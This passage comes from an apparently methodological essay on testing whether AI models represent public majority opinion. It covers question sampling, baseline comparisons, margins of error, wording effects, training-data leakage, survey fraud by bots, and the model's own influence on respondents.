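4. Put the questions to a random sample of people who haven't seen the model's answers. Some answer at once, and others answer after reading arguments or discussing the question. Chance decides who does which.
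5. Ask some of the same people again a few weeks later.
6. Compare the model's score with the scores of some simple guesses, and report separately how the model did when those guesses were wrong.

The first step, choosing the questions, determines what the score measures. If the tester draws questions in proportion to how often users ask them, the score describes a typical conversation but may miss rare but important questions. To cover these, the tester can draw extra questions from an important group and then give each one less weight in the total. It would also help to draw extra questions for which different explanations of people's earlier answers lead to different predictions, like the test questions in the Deep Value Benchmark.

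For the third step, Bafna and colleagues point out that any survey with new questions has a gap between the day researchers finish the questionnaire and the day interviews begin. Someone testing representation should use that gap to record both the model's own answer to each question and its forecast of the public's answer. They should also count refusals. If a model declines 80 of 200 questions and matches the majority on 108 of the other 120, it scores 90%, but that score is misleading unless the tester reports the refusals with it.

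The fourth step covers several of the possible targets of representation, though not people's interests or what they would endorse after living with a decision. The University of Maryland Program for Public Consultation's *Survey on Democracy* (2026) gives respondents arguments for and against some of the policies it asks about and takes about 20 minutes. Full deliberation takes far more time and money, so a tester might organise it for only 20 of the 200 questions. The developer should say beforehand which target the model is meant to hit, because otherwise the developer can wait for the results and advertise whichever score is highest.

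Getting 1,000 immediate answers to each of 200 questions takes 10,000 people if each person answers 20 questions. That is expensive, but the 2006–2022 surveys about Congress were larger, with about 20,000 respondents in odd years and 60,000 in even years.

### What to compare the model with

A score of 75% could be good or poor, depending on how easy the questions were. One baseline for comparison is a party-line guess, which assumes that all voters agree with the party they voted for and counts the voters on each side. If the parties have no position on a question, this guess is impossible, and the question is probably new.

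Another is a left-right guess. Before the survey, several people independently decide which answer to each question is the left-wing one. The tester then predicts the majority answer from how the same public split on older left-right questions. Some questions will have no clear left-wing answer, as with European integration for Dutch voters in 1994, and these questions need their own category.

A third comparison is with a very small survey. If 60% of the public support a policy, a random sample of 100 people will show a majority in favour about 97% of the time. Few models could match that on unfamiliar questions, so a model's main advantage is answering thousands of them immediately and at almost no cost.

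A small survey is less helpful for predicting what each person thinks. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* compared GPT-5-mini with statistical models trained on real answers about people's own health. GPT-5-mini's predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with people's answers. The statistical models reached 0.33 after training on 100 answers and 0.46 after 1,000. Health is a much more familiar subject than most unasked questions, so GPT-5-mini's advantage over a model trained on 100 answers might not hold for those questions.

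For a model that represents one person, the tester also needs to know how often people agree with themselves. Broockman's correlation of 0.56 gives a rough idea. If opinions follow bell curves and the public is evenly divided, the chance that someone takes the same side twice is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(0.56)}{\pi} \approx 0.69$$

The same formula gives 54% for a guess based on the person's answer about one other issue. A model that predicted someone's settled opinion perfectly would still match only about 77% of their later answers. That could be better than the person's own earlier answer would do, because the earlier answer also contains random error. A personal delegate that scores 70% on such questions is therefore doing well, and one that scores 95% probably had access to the answers. People will probably be less consistent on subjects they have never thought about, so the highest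 achievable score will be lower.

### What a score of 75% can hide

Suppose a tester runs the protocol on 200 questions. On 150 of them the majority takes the side that the left-right guess predicted, and on the other 50 it doesn't. The results are as follows:

| Questions | Number | The model matches the majority | The left-right guess matches the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public follows its usual pattern | 150 | 135 (90%) | 150 (100%) |
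| The public departs from it | 50 | 15 (30%) | 0 (0%) |
| All | 200 | 150 (75%) | 150 (75%) |

The model's total of 75% is better than the two-thirds that American legislators managed on laws that later went to a referendum, but no better than a guess that anyone could make from old polls. It matched the public on only 15 of the 50 unusual questions, or 30%, and these are the questions where people most need a representative who knows them well. A coin toss would have matched about 25, which suggests that the model tends to follow the public's general outlook even when the public doesn't.

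With so few unusual questions, the 30% is imprecise. Its margin of error is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{50}} \approx 0.13$$

or 13 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 43%. This is enough to show that the model does worse than a coin toss on such questions, but not enough to rank it against another model that scores 40%. The margin for the other 150 questions is about 5 points. To halve the 13-point margin, the tester would need 200 unusual questions. If those still made up a quarter of the total, the whole test would need 800 questions.

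The real margin is probably wider, because the formula assumes that questions are unrelated. Ten questions about assisted dying, for example, provide closer to one question's worth of information than ten. Bafna and colleagues had only 22 questions, and the range around their correlation of 0.71 is 0.34 to 0.90.

The tester can't score questions on which the public is almost evenly split. Suppose 51% of 1,000 respondents say yes. The margin of error is about 3 points, so the true share could easily be 49%, and the tester doesn't know which answer most people would give. Whether the model was marked right or wrong would depend mostly on who happened to be sampled. The tester could also put the question in the wrong row of the table, because they can't tell whether the public followed its usual pattern.

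One way to handle nearly even splits is to decide in advance to leave out every question on which between 47% and 53% say yes. *Collective Representation in Congress* also tried giving partial credit. If 51% of 1,000 respondents say yes, the probability that a majority of the population is in favour is about 0.74, so a yes would earn 0.74 of a point and a no would earn 0.26. This keeps every question in the test, but many close questions would pull any model's score towards 50%, so two models should be tested on the same questions. In Matsusaka's data, legislators matched the majority 60.4% of the time in districts where the previous election had been close and 67.7% elsewhere, which suggests that divided districts are also harder for them to represent.

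### Wording

A new question may have no true majority, because the answer can depend on how the pollster phrases it. New York's congestion charge had a clear majority against it in one poll and a plurality in favour of keeping it in another. The tester can measure this problem by writing two versions of each question, one asking whether to adopt a proposal and the other whether to reject it. If the majority changes sides with the wording, the question shouldn't count. The share of questions that fail would show how often there was a majority view to represent. Giving the model both versions would also show whether it agrees with whatever it reads.

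Laws that bundle several measures need more care. For the 2017 American tax bill, researchers asked people separately about some of its main parts and about the whole package. Some people supported the package without liking everything in it, as members of Congress often do, so a model has to answer the same version of the question as the public did.

Louwerse and Andeweg warn that voters and politicians may understand a survey question differently even when both get the same wording. They suggest that questions about specific policies may cause fewer misunderstandings than abstract scales. The same should apply to models. A question about whether two doctors must approve each request for an assisted death leaves less room for misunderstanding than one about whether patients should have more autonomy.

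### Leakage

A model that answers before the public does may still have read polls on nearly identical questions. Of Bafna and colleagues' 22 questions, only nine were new to their survey in both subject and answer scale. A tester should therefore search for earlier polls on the subject and report results separately for questions that closely resemble earlier ones.

When researchers can't conduct new interviews, they can only look for signs that a model remembers the existing results. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) tested four models on a survey whose results had been public for well over a year. The researchers reasoned that a model repeating remembered results would get individual countries' figures almost exactly right. They also removed or changed information in the prompts to see whether the predictions responded as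 inferences would. Such checks can detect a model that reproduces published figures, but a vague memory of the results could still improve its predictions and be harder to detect.

Leakage can also happen after the test. Once the tester publishes the questions and results, they may end up in the next model's training data, so each question can be used only once. Bafna and colleagues note that a repeated survey solves this by supplying new questions every year. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer could also read the questions and adjust the model before the survey ends. The tester should therefore fix the exact model version in advance and record all the answers at once.

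### Whose majority counts

Chatbots have users in many countries, and the majority view may differ between groups. Suppose 70% of a country's adults live in cities, and 60% of city adults support a new rule but only 20% of rural adults do. National support is then 48%. A model's answer in favor of the rule would match the majority view in cities, where most adults live, but go against the national majority.

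No statistical method can decide which of these publics a model should represent. The developer has to choose one and name it before the test, and the tester can then publish results for the main groups as well. Predicting one division well doesn't guarantee predicting another. Bafna and colleagues' model predicted which questions would separate city residents from those in the surrounding county almost as well as half of the real sample could predict the other half, but it failed to predict which questions would separate conservatives from liberals.

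It is also getting harder to be sure that the respondents are people. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* warns that some people use AI to fake survey answers on a large scale. This would be especially damaging here, because the tester would partly be comparing the model with itself. If 47% of real people agree with the model, but a tenth of the "respondents" are bots that always do, the survey will show

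$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.47 = 0.523$$

or 52.3% agreement, and the model will appear to have the majority on its side. Recruitment by post from a list of addresses makes this kind of fraud harder than it is on panels that anyone can join online. The Program for Public Consultation's survey used several such panels and had a response rate of 8.3%, so a tester would want a better sample than that.

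### People who have already heard from the model

The hardest objection to answer is that the model may have shaped the opinions it is tested against. Hiding its recorded answers from respondents removes only the most direct influence, because many respondents will have used the same chatbot, or an earlier version, and may have discussed related subjects with it.

An experiment can measure the short-term effect of the model's answer on people's opinions. The tester shows the answer to a randomly chosen part of a separate sample, then asks everyone in the sample the question. If 46% say yes without seeing the model's yes and 52% say yes after seeing it, the model could create the majority it appears to represent. Congruence on that question would then be poor evidence that the model had understood people, and the tester should report this next to the score. Complicated questions may need especially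 careful checking, because Swiss voters seemed to follow their narrowly elected legislators on such questions.

Gradual influence over years is harder to measure. Asking the same people a set of questions before a new model's release and again a year later would work better than comparing chatbot users with non-users, who differ in age, education and much else. The set would include questions on which the model takes a side and some on which it stays neutral. If opinion moved towards the model where it takes a side, with no similar drift on the neutral questions, the model would be the likely cause, though news coverage of the same issues could produce the same pattern.
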